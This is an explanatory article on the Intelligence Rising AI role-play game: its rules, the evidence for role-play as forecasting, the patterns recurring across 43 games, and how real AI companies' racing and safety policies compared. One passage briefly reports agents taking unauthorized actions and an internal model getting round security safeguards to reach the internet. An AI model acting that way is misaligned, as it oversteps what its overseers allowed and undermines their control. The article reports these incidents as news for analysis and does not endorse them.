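# Intelligence Rising: an AI role-play game and its record as a forecast

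## How the game was built and how it is played

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about the arrival of very powerful AI. Small teams play the US and Chinese governments and large technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. In about four hours, they play through roughly a decade in which AI keeps getting more capable. A facilitator runs the game, decides the results of the players' moves and describes how the world changes. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, conceived the game and developed it with Ross Gruetzemacher, now at Wichita State University, James Fox of Oxford, and others.

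A tabletop exercise is a role-play that lasts a few hours and has a facilitator and some fixed rules. The format descends from military wargames. People use it mostly for teaching, but they also use role-play to forecast. Participants play the decision-makers and deal with one another, and their decisions are treated as a prediction, or at least as one way things could go. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching exercise that is also useful for exploring plausible futures. Whether its imagined AI races tell us anything about the real one depends a good deal on the rules, because the designers built in some of what happens in the game.

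### From three players to a charity

The first session took place in July 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed. Avin, visiting from Cambridge, played out an AI future with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, who both worked at the institute. It "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a web page on the game's history.

For the next two years Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran free-form versions of the game. Players chose their own roles and tried whatever they could think of, and the facilitator decided the results, sometimes using a random number generator. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), the first paper on the game, reproduces the closing bulletin from one session, in which three people played the presidents of the US, China and the EU. The bulletin is set in 2035. Unemployment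 is 17.1%, but a universal basic income keeps most people content. Sources have told the New York Times that someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and their confidence that it is safe ranges from 25% to 75%. China is about to settle 10,000 people on Mars.

The early free-form games were hard to compare. In September 2019, the designers and some new collaborators spent five days at the Oxford institute turning the exercise into a structured tabletop game, with fixed teams, numbers for each team's resources and a chart of AI research. They held a second workshop in February 2020. Because of the pandemic, they then moved the game online, using Google Slides and Discord, and began testing it that April. The online version's core rules stayed much the same until July 2024, when the 43-game record in the 2025 paper ends. In 2023, the designers introduced a "policy tree", which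 reflects newer research on how to govern frontier AI. The 2025 paper leaves out the games that used it.

A UK charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, now manages the game. It was registered in November 2022, according to Open Charities, a copy of the charity register. In 2024 it took over the game's assets from the individual contributors. By 2025, the company teams could play as OpenAI or DeepSeek (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025). The charity has since designed a second game, Science 2030, with Google DeepMind. *Science 2030*, by Brammer, Vora and colleagues, presents that game as a way to explore how AI may affect science and society. The two organisations took it to the SXSW London festival in June 2026, where it was advertised as a way to "windtunnel" the next five years of AI for science (SXSW London, *Decision-Making at the Edge*, 2026).

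### One turn

The standard game has four teams, two states and two companies, usually with two or three people each. When the game was still free-form, the designers tried other roles, but they found that actors who could neither do advanced AI research nor regulate it had little to do and seldom changed the outcome.

A turn stands for two years and takes about half an hour. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slide deck used to brief players, allows for four to six turns. CSER's page mentions exercises of ten to fourteen years, which would be five to seven turns.

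Each team first works out a strategy and then negotiates with the others, for example over a treaty, a joint safety project, or a favour in return for light regulation. Promises made at this stage are not binding, so a company can sign an agreement to hold back on research and continue it in secret.

Each team then chooses two policy actions. These are free-form, so a government might offer visas to AI researchers, blockade Taiwan or try to nationalise a company. The limit of two is meant to make attention scarce, so that a government dealing with an election has less left for AI. Each team also assigns its AI researchers, counted in units of "talent", to research projects or products. Teams can keep either kind of move secret, although according to the briefing slides at least one of the two policy actions must be public.

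All the teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves the moves together, rolling dice when the result is uncertain and telling teams privately about secret moves. The facilitator then describes the new state of the world, and the next turn starts from there.

The US holds an election every second turn. The facilitator settles it with a die roll that takes account of factors such as unemployment, the economy and foreign interference, and the US team may then have to play a president of the other party. When teams have signed a treaty on AI, the facilitator can ask each of them in secret whether it complies or defects. Defecting is harder the more effort the signatories put into verification.

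### Powers, research and the safety roll

Every team has four scores: hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget. Teams use hard power for military action, soft power to shape public narratives, attract talent and get laws passed, and cyber power to hack other teams and keep them out. They can spend their budget to raise the other three scores. Facilitators use the scores to settle contests. For instance, if the US government tries to take over a company, the company's lawsuit may become a test of soft power.

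All the teams share a single global stability score, which started at 7 out of 10 in one typical game. Hostile acts lower it. So do "concerns", which are harms that the designers attached in advance to particular uses of AI and that keep lowering the score until a team deals with them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states to clean up, unless governments act early. A government team that is always catching up is therefore close to a built-in outcome, meaning one that the rules or the facilitator's judgement make likely whatever the players choose.

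The technology tree is a chart of AI research in which earlier steps unlock later ones. The online version reduced it to two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. Each step brings rewards. At the first level of the language lane, a paper on a general language model earns a team one unit of talent, a text-completion product earns one point of budget, and automated propaganda earns one point of soft power. The fourth and last level is radically transformative AI (RTAI), with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. RTAI can be either AGI, which in this game means a single agent pursuing goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a broad set of specialised systems that together have the same range of abilities.

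In the 2020 version, each unit of talent on a project gave the team one die. As an illustration, if a die succeeds one time in six and one success is enough, one unit of talent gives a 17% chance of a breakthrough and five give a 60% chance (1 − (5/6)⁵). In the briefing slides, a 5 or a 6 counts as a success, which raises the chances to 33% and 87% if one success is still enough. Under either rule, a team with plenty of talent can come close to ensuring its breakthroughs, and because some breakthroughs provide more talent, an early lead tends to grow.

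A team wins if one of its four scores is three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops RTAI. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if anyone develops RTAI without sufficient safety measures. The last condition depends on the safety roll, a dice roll that decides whether a system is safe when a team deploys it. Safety technologies are on the same tree as the other projects, so researchers who work on them are not helping their team reach RTAI first. Facilitators have differed somewhat in how they judge a system's degree of safety. If several teams deploy in the final turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system makes everyone lose. If two teams each had a 70% chance of deploying a safe system (again, an invented number), the chance that both systems were safe would be 49%.

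### Can role-play forecast anything?

Avin and colleagues argue for role-play by asking when the method fits. They take three conditions from the policy scholar Edward Parson and two from J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School:

1. The outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several parties.
2. Nobody has a clear list of the options open to them.
3. Many complex organisations may have to work together.
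4. People expect large changes. (If changes are small, extrapolating from the past will do.)
5. The decision-makers are in conflict.

In such a situation, they think, one expert cannot follow all the moves and countermoves, but a room of people with opposed goals produces them easily. AI development seems to meet the conditions fairly well. The fifth condition needs some care because the designers made talent scarce partly to create rivalry, so conflict among the players is weak evidence that there would have been conflict without that scarcity.

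Stories of role-plays that predicted events correctly are easy to find, but they prove little because nobody collects the role-plays that were wrong. Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001) recounts how senior US officers played through the bombing of North Vietnam and found that a limited campaign would fail. The president chose a limited campaign, which failed. Experiments provide better evidence of how well role-plays predict events.

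In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) tested three forecasting methods on six real disputes whose outcomes almost none of the participants knew. The disputes included a nurses' strike over pay, a disagreement between American football players and team owners over revenue, and an argument within a steel company about a new plant. Role-players, mostly university students, each received one part and a description of the dispute. They met in groups and acted it out until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour, then marked which item on a short list matched their decision. Other participants read the material and used their own unaided judgement to pick the most likely decision from the list. Green also sent the material to 558 game theorists, of whom 21 returned forecasts. Averaged over the six disputes, the role-plays matched the real decision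 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists, 28% for unaided judgement and 27% for picking at random.

Some commentators suggested that the game theorists might have done better on other kinds of conflict. In response, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three disputes of the kinds that game theorists had chosen to study, and kept the five earlier ones in which the opposing parties interacted. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

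| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football pay dispute | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance sales through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel plant investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
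| Iraq and Syria over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play has the highest accuracy in every row. Green dropped a dispute about a drug company's board, the only one where game theorists had beaten the role-players (84% to 76%), which accounts for some of the fall in the game theorists' average. Role-play's accuracy seems to come from the interaction between players. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, asked 27 naval postgraduates and 103 second-year students to think hard about how each party would see the situation, but this did not improve their forecasts. Novices who played out the same nine conflicts reached 60% accuracy.

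There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. First, they come from a very small circle of researchers. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that the biases in Green's design favoured game theory and that role-play's true lead is therefore probably larger. But Armstrong and his colleagues had supplied the role-play data for four of the six conflicts. Second, role-play has closer competitors than the table suggests. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports 45% for structured analogies, where forecasters reason systematically from similar past disputes.

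The larger problem is that a nurses' strike has little in common with ten years of AI development. Green's players faced one dispute, with the parties and stakes described in writing, and chose from a list of three to six outcomes. Players of Intelligence Rising make many open-ended decisions, and each turn starts from the results of the last. If five decisions in a row each had Green's 62% chance of matching reality, and the chances were independent, all five would match about 9% of the time. His role-plays also had no technology whose course was itself unknown, and no facilitator to determine the result of each decision. The experiments lend some support to a narrower use of the game, as evidence about a single confrontation, such as what a government does when a rival is about to deploy RTAI. They also weaken the obvious complaint that the players are not really presidents or chief executives,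 since Green's students did not hold the roles they played either.

Wargamers disagree about what their games are good for. John Curry calls professional wargaming "a flawed but useful tool" in the title of an article that Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite. The main objection to treating a wargame as a prediction is that the result comes from a model somebody wrote. A single game is one path through that model, and playing it again with the same designers mostly repeats their assumptions. A game may show that something could happen, but not how likely it is. The makers of Intelligence Rising concede much of this. Avin and colleagues admit that results in the free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", and the 2025 paper acknowledges that facilitators who also designed the game end up "pushing narratives in particular directions".

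They defend role-play on the grounds that it turns up futures people would otherwise dismiss. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), the survey that led to the game, likewise treats wargaming as a way to see what strategies may emerge. That seems reasonable, but if an ending counts in the method's favour because it is surprising, it is hard to see what ending would count against it, and only a comparison with later events can do so.

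### What the first games suggested

By early 2020 the designers had held over 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants, but only a few used the structured rules. Avin and colleagues thought they could begin to see patterns in those few.

In almost all of these games, players kept putting all the resources they could into developing more advanced AI, even when the value of the next advance was unclear and even after earlier advances had proved risky or destabilising. The rules may partly explain this, because the later briefing slides require each team to assign all its researchers every turn. A team could still, in principle, assign them all to safety or to harmless products.

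Cooperation on safety, together with some limits on destabilising uses of AI, seemed to help in every case and was often necessary for all the players to reach a good outcome. Players reached agreements more easily when they were inclined to be public-spirited, started cooperating early, or could all see a common threat, such as a major accident or an unsafe system close to completion. Faced with such a threat, they sometimes forgave earlier spying and sabotage.

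Most players had some idea of what a US president wants and can do, but far fewer knew what the head of a technology company or an AI laboratory cares about. Players on the company teams therefore knew the least about their roles, which may matter for the game's value as a forecast because those teams' decisions drive the research.

Avin and colleagues called these results preliminary. They also warned that the timeline was deliberately fast, with transformative technology arriving while the politics were still recognisable. They chose it partly because nobody can convincingly role-play the world of 2050 or 2100, and partly because it made the game livelier. They wrote that progress at that speed was "in no way certain", and told players so at every debrief. The designers later recalled that they had set the pace faster than their own median estimates and that, to their chagrin, the game's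 pace had proved more accurate than those estimates.

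## What kept happening in 43 games, 2020 to 2024

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher kept running the online game after their first paper, and in 2024 they compared their observations of what had recurred. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. The evidence is mostly what Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher remembered, and they had written notes for fewer than half of the games.

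### How the facilitators pooled their memories

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, recording what had happened in the early, middle, late and final stages and how strongly each of eleven themes had featured. Facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games, and had also written a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. Alexander Saeri, a specialist in drawing out expert judgement who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Each facilitator then separately listed what policymakers ought to know, what kept happening, and how their own views had changed. Saeri led a session in which they put these points on virtual sticky notes and grouped them, sorting the recurring events into twelve groups.

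Avin ran 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, with some overlap. These three designers wrote the paper with Saeri. They admit that their recollections are not independent, because they shared lessons with one another throughout the four years.

A bigger problem with using the record as a forecast is that it has almost no counts. Things happened "often" or "in quite a few games", and a reader could take "quite a few" to mean anything from a fifth of the games to more than half. The wording also varies for the same event. In the main table of results, the side that is behind attacks the leader in "quite a few games". In the preprint's summary, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that races "often" lead to this, and Axios reported that governments "sometimes" do it.

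Twenty-one games took place in the UK, seven in the US, seven in other countries and eight entirely online. None was held in China. A typical game had 8 to 12 players, from groups such as university courses, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. Five games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

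### The Singapore Agreement

One game has a much fuller record than the others. Gruetzemacher ran it remotely on 27 February 2021, and within a week he and several players had written down what happened. The paper's list of games also includes that date. Two people played the US government, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet.

China's player, who had played before, began secretly building up cyber power on the first turn. The US players wanted to speed up safety research and stop research that made AI more capable. After six years of game time, all four teams had signed the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where they negotiated it. The US would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and safety research would be public. The agreement had no arbiter and did not bind companies that nobody was playing, such as OpenAI, so AI kept advancing. An early draft also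 required China to stop hacking and lose one point of cyber power. China's player left that line out of the next version, and the US signed in a hurry without noticing.

China then came close to winning on cyber power alone. To prevent this, the US agreed to overlook Alphabet's research into autonomous cyber weapons, which broke the agreement. Alphabet's player went further and researched human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI. He reasoned that if anyone was going to build transformative AI, it had better be Alphabet, which had the most talent and had done the most safety work. He did the research openly, partly because he did not understand how secret moves worked, and he wrongly thought this one step would be enough. The US team had already used both of its actions and did nothing in the two minutes it had left.

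China spent three points of hard power attacking Alphabet's headquarters in California, and seven points of cyber power damaging its servers and blocking a US military response. China's player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until Gruetzemacher mentioned in a private call that other countries would condone military force. The attack left Alphabet with one unit of talent to roll for AGI, and the roll failed. The US offered to submit to a Chinese-led coalition, but that roll failed too. A new, populist US president then attacked China with strategic nuclear weapons to cripple its technology companies and cyber power.

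The strike failed because China's cyber network was already too spread out. China now dominated the world. It chose to build comprehensive AI services and spent years checking the safety procedures before deploying them. Gruetzemacher rolled a ten-sided die, and the system turned out safe. The game ended with the world under communist rule and the US close to collapse.

Most of the elements of this war came up in other games too. The war itself is limited evidence on its own, because it began with a player's misunderstanding of the rules and a remark by the facilitator.

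### What recurred

When research was public, a race between the companies "almost always" developed. Companies poached talent from one another, favoured projects that would attract more, and put most of their researchers on the basic research that led to RTAI. They also spent a good deal of time telling both governments how important safety was. As RTAI approached, they either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to share the cost, and then hurried to complete the missing safety technologies. In almost every game at least one team championed AI safety, though the facilitators allow that this could be a cynical play for soft power.

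More than one team "often" reached RTAI on the final turn. The facilitators call this "winners take all" rather than "winner takes all". Players frequently resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future.

Teams typically formed national blocs. The players representing China's government and its technology company spent most of their turns at the same table, planning together unprompted. US companies usually sided with Washington but wanted something in return, such as light regulation, and they went behind their government's back much more often than Chinese companies did. In most games, states raced each other indirectly, by funding their companies or buying from them. Direct races between states occurred in "a large minority" of games and often required a government to take over a company.

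Espionage was among the most common events, especially the theft of algorithms or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Late in the game, one bloc often led in cyber power while the other led in AI research, so a successful theft could put both in a position to deploy RTAI on the last turn.

In "quite a few games" the bloc that was behind launched a cyber or military attack to stop the leader from getting RTAI, and in "a few games" a team used nuclear weapons. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, military conflict never improved the outcome, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave everyone a reason to hurry. Taiwan came up often, and in about a third of the most recent games China invaded it, mainly to seize its advanced chip factories. Losing those chips slowed AI development but did not stop it.

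Government policy was "usually" reactive. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance when companies were already pursuing RTAI. In the paper's example, global stability falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, after about eight years of game time. Governments that acted firmly on safety early on sometimes lost interest later. A change from a Democratic to a Republican US president was also "usually very disruptive", because the new president tended to abandon the previous strategy and other countries could no longer rely on US agreements.

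Teams agreed to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly in only a "few" games, and in those games at least one team with strong AI research usually defected. Negotiations that began only when RTAI was close usually failed.

### Nobody delayed deployment

At the last decision of the game, no team ever chose to delay deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost all games.

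Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that games frequently went better when players paused AI development before reaching AGI or comprehensive AI services and used the time to verify safety. Pausing early is a different decision from holding back at the end, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the previous result. Teams can agree on an early pause while nobody has a finished system and turns remain. At the end, one team has to give up a win that is within reach, perhaps with a rival about to deploy.

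The facilitators do not report how many games had an early pause, and they concede that such caution is "perhaps less realistic". Teams that agreed on a pause may also have been better at cooperating generally, in which case the pause was only partly responsible for the good endings.

The 2021 game is an awkward case because China did spend years on safety checks, though perhaps the facilitators counted these as part of development. China had no serious rival left by then, so it could wait with little risk. This suggests that other teams didn't wait largely because they feared a rival.

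### Which outcomes were built in

For each recurring outcome, the table separates what the rules or the facilitator contributed from what the players decided. The division is rough, because the rules also affected what players wanted.

| Outcome | Contribution of the rules or facilitator | Players' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Governments fall behind and stability drops | New AI products bring harms that lower stability until a team deals with them | Whether to regulate early |
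| Companies race | Some breakthroughs bring more talent, and the first safe RTAI wins | How much research to devote to safety |
| Several teams deploy together | The facilitator can announce a breakthrough as an outside discovery that all can use | Whether to deploy |
| China nationalises companies more easily | US attempts face extra checks, which stand for Congress and the courts | Whether to try |
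| US policy swings | There is an election every second turn | What the new president does |
| Treaties fail | The facilitator can ask each party in secret whether it defects | Whether to comply |
| The side that is behind attacks | A rival's victory means defeat, and the facilitator judges the attack | Whether to attack |
| Nobody delays deployment | Waiting may let a rival win | Whether to wait |

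The first row most clearly shows an outcome built into the game, though players could have avoided it by acting early. They rarely did, even after falling behind for several rounds.

The separate safety rolls also contributed heavily to the bad endings in games with several deployments. If three teams each have an 80% chance of deploying a safe system, the chance that all three systems are safe is only 51% (0.8³). To raise that to 90%, each team would need about a 97% chance. This arithmetic assumes that the systems fail independently. If all three relied on the same safety technique, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the joint chance could be as high as 80%. The rules also assume that a safe system cannot contain an unsafe one, and nobody knows whether that is true.

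Arithmetic also partly explains the broken treaties. If each of four signatories independently complies 80% of the time, at least one defects in 59% of cases (1 − 0.8⁴), so most treaties could fail without players being especially deceitful. Players did choose to defect, but a secret question from the facilitator must also have reminded some of them that they could.

We can learn more from the decisions to attack and to deploy, because players had real alternatives, but the rules still encouraged those choices. One of the US players in the 2021 game complained that the only possible outcomes were one party winning or everyone losing. That player regretted giving up on cooperation so easily, but had also felt some obligation to play competitively for the sake of the game. A team on its last turn also has little reason to wait, because the game is about to end, whereas a real company would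 have to live with the consequences.

The players had read a lot about AI races, so they may have acted out the story they expected. This weakens the evidence from the races and the attacks. But people with that background should also be more willing than most to delay a dangerous system, and none of the players did. I expect ordinary executives would be no more cautious under the same rules, although this is weak evidence of how they would act under different rules.

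The game also included start-ups only as outside shocks, though the facilitators acknowledge that start-ups were producing many of the most innovative systems.

### What the facilitators came to believe about war and China

Running the games made the three facilitators much more worried about war, particularly a direct military conflict over AI. They reason that a state without RTAI may see a rival's deployment as a threat to its existence, and so feel justified in making a risky attack just before the rival deploys. They came to think that a good outcome may require an agreement in advance that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because whoever got RTAI first could break it. The signatories would need to inspect one another's most sensitive AI work, a level of cooperation the facilitators call unprecedented.

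They also grew more willing to accept that China might win the race, especially if an agreement protected Western autonomy. Players of the Chinese government tended to put safety first, and when China won, teams had often reduced the risks as far as they could. This is weak evidence about China, because most players came from the US and Europe, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. The games record how Westerners interested in AI risk imagine a Chinese government would behave. The same caution applies to Republican presidents, since the facilitators found that even US citizens had trouble switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's.

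### Do other exercises agree?

RAND, a US research institute, has run hundreds of simulations on advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*, and its published results agree with Intelligence Rising where the two overlap. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, summarise six runs of an exercise in which participants advise the US president. Participants learn that China is starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that a US company believes it has reached AGI and wants government support. Those who thought the first to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive action, while those who stressed safety were more open to an understanding with China. This supports the idea that belief in a decisive prize drives the race, but players did not all respond to the race in the same way. In a separate RAND exercise about a robot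 insurgency, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that participants wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis, which fits the complaint about reactive governments. Both exercises asked what the US should do, so they cannot test whether a rival would attack.

### When the record counts as a forecast

Gruetzemacher and colleagues posted the preprint on 4 October 2024, so its list of patterns counts as a forecast only for events after that date. The games began four years earlier, but the facilitators chose the patterns in 2024, when they already knew about ChatGPT and the rush to buy AI chips. Hindsight may have affected what they remembered or thought important. Claims that appear only in the journal version count as forecasts only for events after 15 February 2025, when it went online.

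Earlier events can only be compared with documents written before them. One is the first paper, from February 2020, though its patterns come from just a few structured games. Written accounts of the Singapore Agreement game, from March 2021, show that players had already imagined a company breaking an AI treaty, but nobody offered the story as a prediction.

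## How AI companies behaved after 2020, compared with the company teams

### Racing while stressing safety

When research was public, the company teams almost always raced, and they spent much time telling governments how much safety mattered. Real companies behaved much the same way after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within four months, Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, Google had announced a rival called Bard, and Anthropic had released its first Claude model. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

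All of this happened before October 2024, so it cannot test the facilitators' list of patterns.

The companies' own safety policies are a cleaner test, because the biggest changes came after the preprint of October 2024. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules about catastrophic risks. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as the research centre GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 15 October 2024, eleven days after the preprint appeared, Anthropic revised the policy but kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But the new version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections.

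OpenAI's rules also depend on what its rivals do. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons. The April 2025 update says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the change to its requirements publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

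Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

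In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition. It wrote that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not establish that they were dangerous, and slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic also wrote that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

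The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. The company did add some obligations, including a public report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in certain cases. That April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

This matches the game well, and it came after the preprint. Anthropic's main argument is close to a definition of a race dynamic, although a company that wants to relax a promise has an interest in blaming its competitors. Unlike the company teams, which often broke their promises in secret, Anthropic and OpenAI published their changes and defended them.

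### Holding models back

No company team ever delayed RTAI over imminent safety concerns. Real companies have restricted or delayed several models, all of them after October 2024.

In November 2026, for example, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

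Other delays followed accidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its agents had taken unauthorised actions. It then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, stopped using some of its riskier training environments (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

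On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the software that detects misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

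That last decision comes closest to the one in the game, because the model existed and the company held back from using it fully. But none of these cases tests the finding yet. The players had a finished RTAI system and could win by deploying it, while Mythos is not RTAI and Anthropic can still sell it to the customers it accepts. The postponed training is more like the early pauses that a few groups agreed on, since neither involved giving up a finished system.

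A team that waited also risked losing far more time than Anthropic did. Anthropic's six-week delay is about 6% of a two-year turn, which is too short for the game to represent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when trading opened after the announcement. The game has no investors who might reward a company for waiting.

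Anthropic has committed to a longer delay if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic would also delay to match its competitors if all of them had strong safety measures. In the 2021 game, China waited for years because it had no serious rival left, which is nearly the same as having the lead Anthropic requires. The policy is therefore consistent with the game on what makes waiting possible. A real test of this idea would need a company to hold back something close to RTAI while a competitor was right behind it.

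### How close the companies are

Often more than one team reached RTAI on the final turn, so the games tended to have several winners. The leading American companies are close enough for that to happen. Amodei wrote that they are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the best American ones.

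The closeness between the companies matches the games, and most of the evidence for it is from after October 2024. It wasn't hard to forecast, though, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues had already watched OpenAI, Anthropic and others catch up with DeepMind, which had the most concentrated research talent in 2019. They wrote that this had challenged the idea of a single winner.

Long turns also make ties likely, because the game usually treats teams that reach RTAI in the same turn as simultaneous. Suppose the leader reaches RTAI at a random moment during a two-year turn. A rival three months behind would reach it in the same turn 88% of the time (21/24), and a rival eight months behind 67% of the time (16/24). In reality, a gap of a few months could matter a lot, especially if the leader can use its new system to speed up its own research. Amodei called even six weeks "very substantial"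 in a race this close.

### Researchers, money and chips

Company teams focused on acquiring "talent", which in the game covered researchers, data and computing power. Alphabet might open research hubs in Europe and Africa, for instance, while Tencent paid for university scholarships and recruited through its popular video games. Computing power became so contentious that the designers made a separate rule for it after a participant asked for one.

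Real companies have sought the same things with far more money than they had in 2020. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record. This matches the game, but it is weak evidence of foresight because the rush for chips was well under way by October 2024, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues cited talk of trillion-dollar computing clusters. They were less sure that start-ups could keep competing without a larger partner such as Microsoft, Alphabet or Amazon. Anthropic's listing shows that a start-up can also raise enormous sums from the public.

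In the game, exciting breakthroughs attract researchers, so competition for talent pushes teams to race. Amodei thinks it can also push companies towards safety. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this effect, but warns in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may praise a practice simply to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits. The game has no rule by which recruits' reasons for joining one team affect the others.

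Anthropic has also moved some of its people to safety work. Nolan reports that dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, had already switched to alignment, security and safeguards by the end of November 2026, and that more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders. Anthropic acted earlier than the company teams, which rushed to finish their safety work at the last minute, but a hundred people is few compared with the thousands it has recruited.

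### Calls to slow down

Company teams lobbied for safety but rarely agreed to slow down. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that players seldom prioritised auditing the companies pursuing RTAI. The researchers saw little coordination among real companies in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each written its own safety framework, and they had made little visible progress towards a common standard.

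By 2026 this part of the record looked less accurate. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote in early June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. Anthropic loosely modeled its idea on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading laboratories would have to take part and prove that they had slowed down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he doubted the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

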